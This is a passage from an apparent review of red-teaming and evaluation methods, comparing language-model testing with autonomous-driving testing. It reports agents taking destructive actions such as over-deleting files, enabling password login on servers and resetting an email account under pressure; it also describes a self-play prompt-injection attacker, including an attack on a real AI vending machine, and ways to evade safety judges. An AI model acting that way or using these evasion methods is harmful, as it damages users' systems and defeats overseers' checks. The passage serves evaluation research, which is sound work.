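Two conclusions follow. A low natural frequency gives no comfort against attack, and a high attack success rate says little about ordinary use. Both can be read off a simple formula. Suppose a share a of all messages comes from attackers, who succeed with a proportion S of them, while ordinary messages fail at a rate F. The overall failure rate is

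(1 − a) × F + a × S

If ordinary messages cause a failure once in ten million times (F), attackers send one message in 10,000 (a), and half of their messages work (S), the overall failure rate is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the rate for ordinary users. A red-team test that measures S gives no information about F, and we can use it to estimate the overall rate only if we also know a.

Safety and security engineers already use different quantities to assess risk. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied a safety method and a security method to the same weaknesses of driving perception. The safety method combines severity, exposure and the chance that someone can still regain control. The security method combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility. They rate the sticker attack as moderately feasible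 because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

One of their ratings shows how easily adversarial and naturally occurring triggers can be confused. In another attack, someone places an object in front of the car that its neural network has never seen. Pavlitska and colleagues also rate this attack as only moderately feasible, but because the input is rare. Rarity is a reason to worry less about such objects falling off trucks, but it doesn't stop someone who has one from deliberately putting it on the road.

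A trigger's rarity can still protect a system a little if the attacker doesn't yet know what works and has to search. But the difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's tools, not on how often ordinary users write the same thing. That difficulty is also easy to misjudge. OpenAI reports that US government testers first thought some flaws in one of its agents were useless to attackers, then used them in an attack that worked about half the time.

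Attackers have limits that natural conditions lack. An attacker can't make it snow heavily, and one who controls a single web page can't change the rest of an agent's environment. Security testers therefore need to list what an attacker can change, while safety testers need to know how often a trigger occurs naturally.

### Ordinary requests that end in harm

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for natural triggers in computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In one example, a user who intends no harm asks the agent to set up an account with limited access on a server. The agent turns on password login for every account, which makes the server easier to break into.

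Their program, AutoElicit, starts from harmless tasks in OSWorld, a standard test for such agents. A language model takes a task and the state of the screen, proposes something that could plausibly go wrong, and changes the instruction slightly to make it more likely. Three other models then check that the new instruction looks like something a user might write, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks, for a few hundred dollars.

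The agent then carries out the changed instruction. If an automatic evaluator finds no harm, the program rewrites the instruction based on what the agent did and tries again, up to ten times. Every rewritten instruction has to pass the same checks. The table gives the share of starting points that led to harm when GPT-5 rewrote the instructions.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
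|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Most of the harm was low or medium in severity. For Haiku, the evaluator rated the harm high or critical for about one starting point in ten. In one common pattern, the agent received a vague request to clean something up and deleted too much.

Three researchers checked a sample of the runs the evaluator had flagged and confirmed 79.5% of them. If that rate applies to all of Haiku's operating-system tasks, the 72.5% figure falls to about 58%.

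For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. They did this to show that the new wording caused the harm, but five runs are too few to be sure. A task that causes harm in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of causing none in five runs, and a 65% chance of causing harm at least once in ten more. Some of the successes may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than from the new wording.

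They also took 117 instructions that people had confirmed as harmful for Haiku or Opus and ran each one three times on each of seven other agents. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet the figure was 41.0%, so between 14% and 41% of its individual runs caused harm. These weaknesses are therefore not limited to one model, and a developer can learn from failures found in a competitor's agent.

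The study shows that agents can do serious damage in response to requests that look innocent, but not how often they do. AutoElicit's instructions read like an ordinary user's, but it keeps changing them until something goes wrong, as an attacker would. The 72.5% is therefore closer to S in the formula than to F. To estimate F, a developer would have to find out how often real users give such instructions, perhaps by looking for similar ones in a random sample of past sessions.

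### An attacker trained by self-play

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) deals with adversarial triggers. It describes a language model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are texts that make a model follow instructions it should ignore. A direct injection comes from the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

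OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which opponents improve by competing against each other. In a typical round of indirect injection, a defending model works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code. GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can test attacks on the defender and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training then updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent.

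When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow style of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. This training took about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the same stage of training its recent main models.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a public competition from 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Some of this advantage comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans with a single attempt and much better when it could run such tests. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that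 GPT-Red never tries.

GPT-Red was also effective outside the training environments. It developed an attack on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used the attack on the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists them much better than older models do. One class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the recreated competition, which left out the additional safeguards of a real product.

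How secure GPT-5.6 looks depends on which attacks are counted. OpenAI reports that it failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On sets of especially strong or unfamiliar attacks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, it was scored as failing between 11% and almost 50% of the time, though some of those failures were scoring errors. None of these figures is the probability that an attack on a user will succeed, since real attackers will choose their own mixture of attacks.

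The results support the conclusions that a capable attacker who could test attacks on GPT-5.1 would have succeeded in most of these scenarios, and that training on such attacks made the next models much harder to break in the same way. Neither conclusion is evidence of how often a model mishandles an honest request. For indirect injections, it would also be wrong to infer that 84% of GPT-5.1's users were in danger, because most web pages and emails contain no attack.

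### Cases that don't fit neatly

The argument about frequency assumes that each input comes either from someone choosing inputs that cause failures or from someone who is not doing so, but some inputs are harder to classify.

An attack that becomes common after somebody posts it online matters in proportion to its frequency, just as fog does. But that frequency depends on whether the attack works. In the earlier system with five inputs, repairing input C lowered the failure rate from 4% to 1%, assuming people kept sending the same inputs. If C is a popular attack, some people will switch to D once C stops working, so the failure rate will fall by less than three percentage points.

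A user who rephrases a request after a refusal is also hard to classify as adversarial or natural. Each new version responds to what failed before, as an attacker's would, but the user may just feel misunderstood, and the messages can look the same. Shapira and colleagues report a case in which a researcher who was not an agent's owner told it a secret by email, then asked it to delete the message, which it had no tool to do. The researcher kept pressing, and the agent eventually suggested resetting its email account, asked for confirmation and did so, which cut off its access to its mail. This was a deliberate test, but a worried person with the same request could have pressed just as hard.

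Persistence therefore raises the failure rate for honest users too. If each new version of a request has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure, someone who tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Developers would miss this if they measured failures per message, so they have to measure them per conversation and include how often people try again. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate rates.

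Finally, an innocent message can have the same effect as an attack. In one of the direct-injection exercises used by Wallace and colleagues, the developer's instructions forbid Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counts such a reply as a violation. Many people write to chatbots in Chinese, so this trigger often occurs naturally, and when an honest user sends it, it belongs with the ambiguous requests. The weakness is in the specification. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of emojis, so a reply in Chinese may not be a real failure.

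## Deciding what counts as a failure: temporal-logic robustness and learned judges

The program that counted a reply in Chinese as a violation was an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. An oracle can also guide the search by showing how close each attempt came to a failure. Driving engineers often have an oracle that produces one number they can use for both purposes. Red-teamers usually have to rely on a trained model, whose score looks similar but has a different meaning.

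### A signed distance to failure

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. An engineer writes a requirement by comparing these quantities with limits and combining the comparisons with words like "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". A program then calculates a robustness value for each requirement from a recorded run.

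A requirement might be that the distance to the car ahead is always above 2 metres. If a simulator measures distances of 5.0, 3.1 and 2.4 metres, the margins are 3.0, 1.1 and 0.4. Because the requirement must always hold, the robustness value is the smallest margin, +0.4. If the distance had fallen to 1.7 metres, the value would have been −0.3. The sign shows whether the run met the requirement, and the size shows how far it was from the limit.

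The other words work in a similar way:

- "not A" reverses the sign of A's value
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger
- "eventually A" takes the largest value that A reaches in the period
- "if A, then B" means "not A, or B"

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the car's peak speed in that period. One run peaked at 119.6, for a value of about +0.4, and another at 120.2, for about −0.2. A parked car would score +120. A pass-or-fail oracle would give the near miss and the parked car the same result, but the searcher can use their robustness values to decide which one to modify.

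### Limits of the robustness value

Only the worst moment affects the robustness value. In the first example, the searcher could cut the opening distance from 5.0 to 3.5 metres and the value would still be +0.4. The worst moment can also switch from one time to another, so the value has kinks where its slope is undefined. Engineers therefore usually minimise it with methods that don't need a slope.

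Units cause trouble when a requirement combines several quantities. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In one run the margins are 20 km/h and 50 revolutions per minute. Because 20 is the smaller number, the search focuses on reducing the speed margin, even though the engine is about 1% below its limit and the speed is 17% below. Rescaling the margins helps, but requires someone to choose the scales.

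For quantities that change in steps, such as the selected gear, the robustness value is constant over large parts of the search space and gives the search no direction. A run can also satisfy a requirement without testing it. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) discuss a system that must grant every request within five time units. In one run nobody makes a request, and the ordinary robustness value is +1, which measures only how far the request signal stayed below its threshold. They describe a variant of the logic that separates inputs from outputs and returns infinity in such cases, to show that the run did not test the requirement.

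The calculation also needs the true distances and speeds, and a conversation has no equivalent of these. Finally, the verdict depends on how well the requirement is written. In the run that peaked at 119.6, the car passed 120 shortly after the 20 seconds ended. It met the requirement as written, and the engineer has to decide whether the requirement should have allowed that.

### What a searcher gains from more than a score

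A robustness value reduces a whole run to one number, and a language model searching for failures may do better with more detail. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with LLM-Falsifier, in which a language model proposes an input for each simulation after seeing the earlier inputs and their robustness values in its prompt. They added information in three stages, starting with the names of the signals and the written requirement, then the system's outputs over time, and finally the moment that determined the robustness value.

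The table shows the average number of simulations before a failure, with the number of successful runs out of ten in brackets. The averages leave out unsuccessful runs. The first two requirements concern the car with the automatic transmission, and the third comes from a model of cars following one another.

| Requirement | Score only | Names and requirement added | Outputs added | Decisive moment added |
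|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 (10) | 1.4 (10) | 1.2 (10) |
| If engine speed stays low, speed at most 35 for 4 seconds | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 15.3 (10) | 9.7 (10) |
| Fifth car-following requirement | 12.0 (10) | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |

For the first requirement, nearly all the benefit came from the names, because a language model can infer from them that full throttle and no braking make a car go fast. For the second, the outputs helped more, because the searcher has to gain speed early while keeping engine speed low. For the third, the extra information made the search worse.

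LLM-Falsifier, using a stronger model and given all the information, came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements in a comparison with the tools from a 2025 competition. It had at most 100 simulations per run, whereas the competition allowed 1,500. On six requirements, its first input caused a failure in every run, but it never found a failure for four others, including two about gears, where the robustness value stays flat. The benchmarks are public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

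In red-teaming, most attackers already get this kind of detail because they can read the target's replies, but the score is the weak part of their feedback.

### Judges, and what their scores measure

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* treated defining harm as a separate step, and most later work needs a similar step. *Toward a public science of model behavior* points out that tests of behaviour generally have no correct answer, though tests of ability usually do. Someone has to write a rubric that defines the behaviour, and another AI system applies it. A behaviour described in words needs this kind of judge, but when Li and colleagues trained an investigator to make a model produce one particular sentence, a program could check the result by comparing strings.

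The rubric is hard to write because people disagree about how to define many behaviours. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) gives the example of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Schwettmann's non-profit laboratory, Transluce, has built Docent, a tool that turns a rough description into a detailed rubric, which experts can correct.

Some judges are classifiers, such as Llama Guard, and others are general language models that assign a score. Bloom, a testing tool from Anthropic, counts a run as showing a behaviour if the run scores at least 7 out of 10.

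Learned judges' scores are easy to mistake for robustness values. If a rule sets a minimum distance, a robustness value of +0.4 metres means the car can come 0.4 metres closer before it breaks the rule. A classifier's score only measures the classifier's confidence that a reply is harmful, so a reply rated 0.4 isn't necessarily closer to being harmful than one rated 0.1. For example, a firm refusal that repeats alarming words from the request might get 0.4, while a calm, useful answer to a dangerous question might get 0.1.

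A search optimises the score it is given, so it can raise a judge's score either by eliciting more harmful replies or by finding replies that the judge misclassifies as harmful. The attacker in ASTPrompter, whose reward came from Llama Guard, could do either. A search that lowers a temporal-logic robustness value can exploit mistakes in the simulator or the requirement, but not in the verdict, which is exact for a given recording.

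### How judge errors distort the failure rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If a share t of all replies are real failures, the judge flags TPR × t of them correctly and FPR × (1 − t) wrongly:

observed rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

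Suppose an attack's true success rate is 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The judge flags 14% of replies as successes (0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14), but only about a third of those (0.045 out of 0.14) are real. This share, called the judge's precision, falls as failures become rarer, because there are more harmless replies to flag by mistake. With one real failure in a thousand replies, the same judge would flag about 10% of replies, and fewer than 1% of those would be real failures.

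A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

t = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example, this gives 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. It would be 2.6% if the tester believed the FPR was 0.12, and 7.3% if they believed it was 0.08.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem, because many tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of several replies. If the judge has a 10% chance of flagging each harmless reply, independently of the others, ten attempts against a model that never does anything harmful would "succeed" 65% of the time. Even with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a "success".

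### How reliable judges are in practice

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether this happens in red-teaming. The study sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four open-weight models, both directly and using four kinds of attack. One attack, best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. A judge called StrongREJECT selected the replies that seemed harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5. The ratings concerned whether the model had complied, so replies rated 3 or more counted as harmful even if their information was wrong.

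The first judge counted all of these replies as successful attacks, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

The study then gave the replies to four other judges. One, JailJudge, had an AUROC of between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The lowest value came from an attack that is refined using a judge's feedback. This is consistent with the feedback steering the attack toward replies that judges misread, but one judge and one model are weak evidence. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

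The title overstates the result somewhat. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the study as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. The study also can't show how many harmful replies judges miss, because nobody rated the replies that StrongREJECT had judged harmless. The result still matters for red teams because they report the flagged replies as their findings.

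In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied failures that learned judges miss. They gave four judges 100 chat replies, half of which people had labelled harmful. They then had a language model retell the replies as stories, and a person confirmed that this hadn't changed which ones were harmful. In another test, they placed harmless answers before and after each reply.

| Judge | Accuracy on original replies | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Missed when told as a story | Missed with harmless text added |
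|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

With 50 harmful replies, each one accounts for two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are clear. The judge that was most accurate on the original replies missed every harmful reply once harmless text was added around it. An attacker trained with this judge would get no reward for such replies, and a developer who relied on it would think the model was safe.

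Much of the gap between the 92% and 93% in the table and the 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes from how common harmful replies are. Half of the replies in the test by Eiras and colleagues were harmful. If only 5% had been, WildGuard, with the same error rates, would have flagged 4.9% of all replies correctly and 11.4% wrongly, a precision of 30%. A judge can therefore agree with people nine times out of ten on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of the replies a search returns as failures.

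Judges have done better in some tests of agents. In Jones and colleagues' study of computer-use agents, people confirmed about four in five of the flagged runs they checked. Harm was common in those tests, which raises precision, and a deleted file is easier to confirm than a borderline remark. A written rule could also detect a deleted file.

### Temporal-logic rules for agents

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, apply temporal logic to the actions of tool-using agents. They use linear temporal logic, which works with statements that are true or false at each step instead of with measured quantities. One could write, for example,

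G( delete → O confirm )

where G means "at every step" and O means "at some point up to now". The rule requires that whenever the agent deletes something, the user has already confirmed it.

Their program records every tool call and its result. At each step it also checks the facts that the rules mention, such as whether a certain file exists. A model checker, a program that tests whether a sequence of states obeys a formula, then determines whether a rule was broken. In one of their examples, an agent runs a script that creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes it. The agent's log shows only that the script ran, and the folder is absent from the final state, but a rule that the folder must never exist is broken as soon as it appears.

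Fu and colleagues compared the rules with two judges on 800 attacks against an agent. One judge was a language model that read the log, the tools' code and the final files. The other was an agent that could explore a copy of the final environment. The researchers then changed the record in four ways without altering the agent's actions. For example, they added a claim that the run had been secure, or deleted the agent's written reasoning.

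| Oracle | Attacks counted as successful | Attacks hidden in a tool's code counted as successful | Security verdicts that at least one change reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 70.1% | 92.5% | 25.4% |
| Agent judge | 49.0% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Temporal-logic rules | 84.1% | 99.0% | 0% |

The rules score 0% in the last column by design, because they use only the recorded actions and facts, which the changes didn't affect. This consistency doesn't show that the rules are correct. Some of the judges' reversals may come from randomness in their output. The disagreement in the middle column is harder to dismiss, since the agent judge missed about nine in ten of the attacks that the rules detected.

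Rules can detect only what the program records. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues recorded the environment only at the end of each run. The measured success rate of attacks hidden in downloaded skill packages fell from 94.5% to 20.0%, although the runs were the same.

Here too, a run may never test a requirement. In several set-ups, Mistral Small completed none of the tasks that involved skill packages, and none of the attacks in those tasks succeeded. Because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition, Fu and colleagues also report the share of work an agent completes without any attack succeeding, which was 0% in these cases.

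Someone also has to write the rules. Fu and colleagues had a language model write 956 rules that describe successful completion of the tasks, and after spot checks they corrected 128, mostly for being too strict. The language model could run each task and revise its rules. Direct translation seems to go much worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

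These rules guide a search less well than a robustness value does, because they give only a yes or no. A tester could give partial credit, for instance when an agent opens a secret file but doesn't send it anywhere. But many harmless tasks require opening the file, so partial credit would not reliably measure how close the agent came to a leak.

### A graded signal for rare behaviour

A yes-or-no verdict is least helpful when failures are rare. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts, an attacker that samples a few replies will almost never get a reward. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which Schwettmann describes as a smoother reward. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

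The method uses a second model, called the proposal model, that shows the behaviour more readily than the target. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains how the reward works. For each prompt x, the proposal model writes a reply y, and a judge scores it. The reward adds a correction for how likely the target would have been to write the same reply. In its basic form it is

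S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where S is the judge's score, p is the target's probability of the reply and q is the proposal model's. If a new prompt makes such replies ten times as likely under the target, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the reward rises by about 2.3. Ordinary sampling would probably have shown no harmful reply in either case.

A small example shows why this gives a lower bound. Suppose only two replies show the behaviour, and the target writes them with probabilities 0.0006 and 0.0004, so the true rate is 0.001. Suppose also that the proposal model writes only these two, each half the time, so we can leave out the judge's score. The average of log p − log q is then −6.93, which gives a rate of 0.00098, just below the true one. If the proposal model wrote the first reply 90% of the time, the bound would fall to 0.0008. The bound never exceeds the true rate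 because the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average.

Like a robustness value, this reward shows progress before the first failure, but it measures how improbable the bad reply still is rather than how bad the actual reply was. The judge's errors remain in S, so an attacker can still exploit them. The searcher also needs the target's probabilities, which is one reason the method suits open-weight models. As Schwettmann notes, the bound concerns how often a given prompt leads to the behaviour, not how often such situations occur in the real world.

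*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* adds ordinary replies from the target to the reward, since these become informative once the attacker's prompts start to work. *BLOOM-WILT* instead looks for rare behaviour by changing how the target's replies are sampled, so that relevant ones come up earlier. It found more of the behaviour than a standard auditing model in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

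### Which failures can be written as rules

A rule works when the failure consists of events or quantities that a program can record and the rule's author can describe in advance. Most requirements for driving perception are of this kind. For language models, a rule can often check only part of a failure.

| Failure | What a rule can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files without permission | Whether a confirmation came first | Whether the user understood what would be deleted |
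| An agent leaks a password | Whether the password appears in an outgoing message | Whether a hint gives it away |
| An agent pays the wrong person | Whether the recipient is on an approved list | Which approved person the user meant |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | Whether a stated dose exceeds a fixed limit | Whether the advice is safe for this patient |
| A chatbot flatters a user | Almost nothing | Whether the praise was deserved |

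If a rule covers the whole failure, a red team has little reason to use a judge, which is less consistent and which the attacker can exploit. A rule that covers only part of the failure can still help check the judge. For example, if testers plant a unique password in an agent's files, a program can find every message that contains it. The testers can then have the judge label the same runs and count its misses and false alarms to get the two error rates for the formula.

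Those rates apply only to leaks of that kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject, so a judge that reliably recognises leaked passwords may still be poor at recognising flattery. For failures that no rule covers, people have to label a sample of replies. The sample should include replies that the judge passed, so that people can estimate how many failures the judge missed.

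## Whether failures found in simulation happen in use

Even a perfect oracle can only establish whether the system failed in a particular run. If that run was simulated, an engineer still has to find out whether the result would be the same on a road. Language-model developers have the same problem when they test a model with a simulated user, files and tools.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart. The gap can cause two errors. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't occur in reality, so engineers waste time on it. False confidence results when a real failure doesn't appear in simulation. This is usually more dangerous, because engineers won't look for a failure that no test has shown.

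One review covers 235 studies, most of which try to make simulators more realistic. The most common check, used in 107 studies, compared sensor data or perception results. Only eight studies reported how often tests passed or how often the automated system had to hand over control. A more lifelike image may not change how the car behaves, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a collision if the car brakes at the last moment.

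### Simulated tests repeated on a track

The most direct way to measure both errors is to run the same tests in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* with a full-size car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a digital copy of a test site in California and simulated the car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The search could vary when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

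About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a motorised dummy: two unsafe ones, three safe ones close to unsafe ones in the search space, and two with only safe neighbours. The two unsafe cases were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The five safe cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs.

The first percentage is very uncertain because it comes from only eight runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

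The second percentage doesn't show that the search missed few real failures. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 unsafe cases would also fail on the track, the search found about 16 real failures. The other 1,268 cases passed in simulation, but if just 1.3% of them would fail on the track, the search missed as many real failures as it found. Fifteen runs are too few to tell whether the true share is above or below 1.3%, especially since ten of them used cases chosen for being close to failures.

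In the one hidden failure, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The simulated margin was wider than in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe, so the simulated run's robustness value did not indicate the risk, although failures in neighbouring cases did.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the mismatches:

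- GPS error could make the car start from a slightly different place.
- The simulator's physics were imperfect. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope badly.
- The simulated lidar could return fewer points than the real one.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings, which could change its timing.
- A person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

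Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, so a team can check only a few of the failures a search finds.

### A small car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could do many more runs because their car was one-sixteenth of normal size and drove around an 11-metre indoor track. They also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and the track. They tested three neural networks for steering, and corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths each. They ran every combination on both the physical and the simulated track, which gave 285 pairs of runs.

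The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, usually by leaving the track for good. If those 86 were all corrupted-image tests, the published totals imply that about 18 of the 199 simulated failures did not occur on the physical track.

| Study | Simulated failures that did not occur in reality | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 3 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
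| Stocco and colleagues, small car, corrupted images | About 18 of 199 tests | 25 of 86 tests |

The low share of false alarms for the small car is partly due to how harsh the tests were. About 70% of them made the simulated car fail, and a corruption strong enough to do that will often make a real car fail too.

Another 36 pairs of runs used adversarial images, in which a calculated pattern pushes the steering to one side. The simulated car failed 32 of these tests and the physical car 22, and no test went worse on the physical track than in simulation. The simulator thus tended to overstate the harm from attacks, although it tended to understate the harm from ordinary image problems. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes the adversarial patterns less effective.

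The two cars did not run the same software, which is a weakness of the study. The researchers trained each network once on simulated images and once on real ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between the trained networks rather than between the tracks.

Agreement between parts doesn't guarantee agreement between whole systems. The steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took different paths. A tester who compared only the commands would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was accurate.

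Simulation can still help choose which tests to repeat in reality. The uncertainty of the networks' steering predictions was a useful guide. Repeating only the 42 tests that passed in simulation with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed.

### When the same simulation gives different results

Some simulated tests are flaky, meaning the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave significantly different results when tests were repeated with identical starting conditions. Collisions and heavy use of the computer's resources increased the variation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky.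 *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, and discarded them.

Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the reality gap, though it can easily be mistaken for one. Suppose a scenario causes a failure in 20% of simulated runs. A search that runs it once and happens to get a failure will record the scenario as failing. If the car then fails in one of five track runs, the other four will look like false alarms, even though the simulator and the track agree exactly on the failure rate. This may explain some of the three track runs in the pedestrian experiment that were safe for cases that were unsafe in simulation.

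To separate the two problems, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four recorded track runs five times, using the pedestrian's actual timing. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation among the simulated paths came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. On a measure that averages differences in position and timing, each track run was still about 3.5 to 6 times as far from its simulations as they were from each other.

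Repeating a simulation shows how often a test fails in that simulator, but not whether the simulator is right. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system failed on a road in two simulators but passed on the same road in a third. At least one of the simulators must be wrong about what a real car would do there.

The randomness can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that can send different lifts when the same test is repeated, even in a deterministic simulator. Language models also usually give varying outputs when the same prompt is repeated, because they sample each token from a probability distribution.

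### What a language-model test can copy exactly

A tester of language models has an advantage over Stocco and colleagues, because the tested model can be the same one that users will get. If it is a different model, the attacks may not transfer. The tester can also copy a text file exactly, whereas a simulated lidar only approximates a real one. The differences between test and use therefore lie mostly in the environment.

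| Part of the environment | In a typical simulated test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Written for the test | The product's own instructions |
| Tools | A language model invents the results | Real programs, with real errors and permissions |
| Files | A few invented ones | Whatever has built up over the years |
| Users | A language model follows a plan | People who change the subject or give up |
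| Filters around the model | Often absent | May block a request or a reply |

Each of these differences can cause a false alarm or hide a real failure. An attack that works on the bare model is a false alarm if a filter in the finished product would block it. If an agent deletes the wrong files only when a folder is cluttered, a test with a tidy folder will miss the failure. In OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment.

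*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation with real use for a customer-service agent at the bank Nubank. For each of four released versions of the agent, a simulator played customers in 250 conversations and invented the results of the agent's tool calls. The researchers applied the same five pass-or-fail checks to these conversations and to 1,000 real ones per version. Across the four versions, the average simulated and real scores were highly correlated.

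This suggests that simulation can help rank versions, although there were only four, and a random ranking would be right one time in 24. It doesn't show that any particular simulated failure would happen to a real customer. The simulation also couldn't reveal faults in the bank's own software, because the agent never connected to it. Nubank therefore uses simulation to choose candidates and then tests them on real customers. In one such test, a successor developed with the help of simulation raised the share of cases resolved without human support by 4.9 percentage points.

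### Tests that the model recognises

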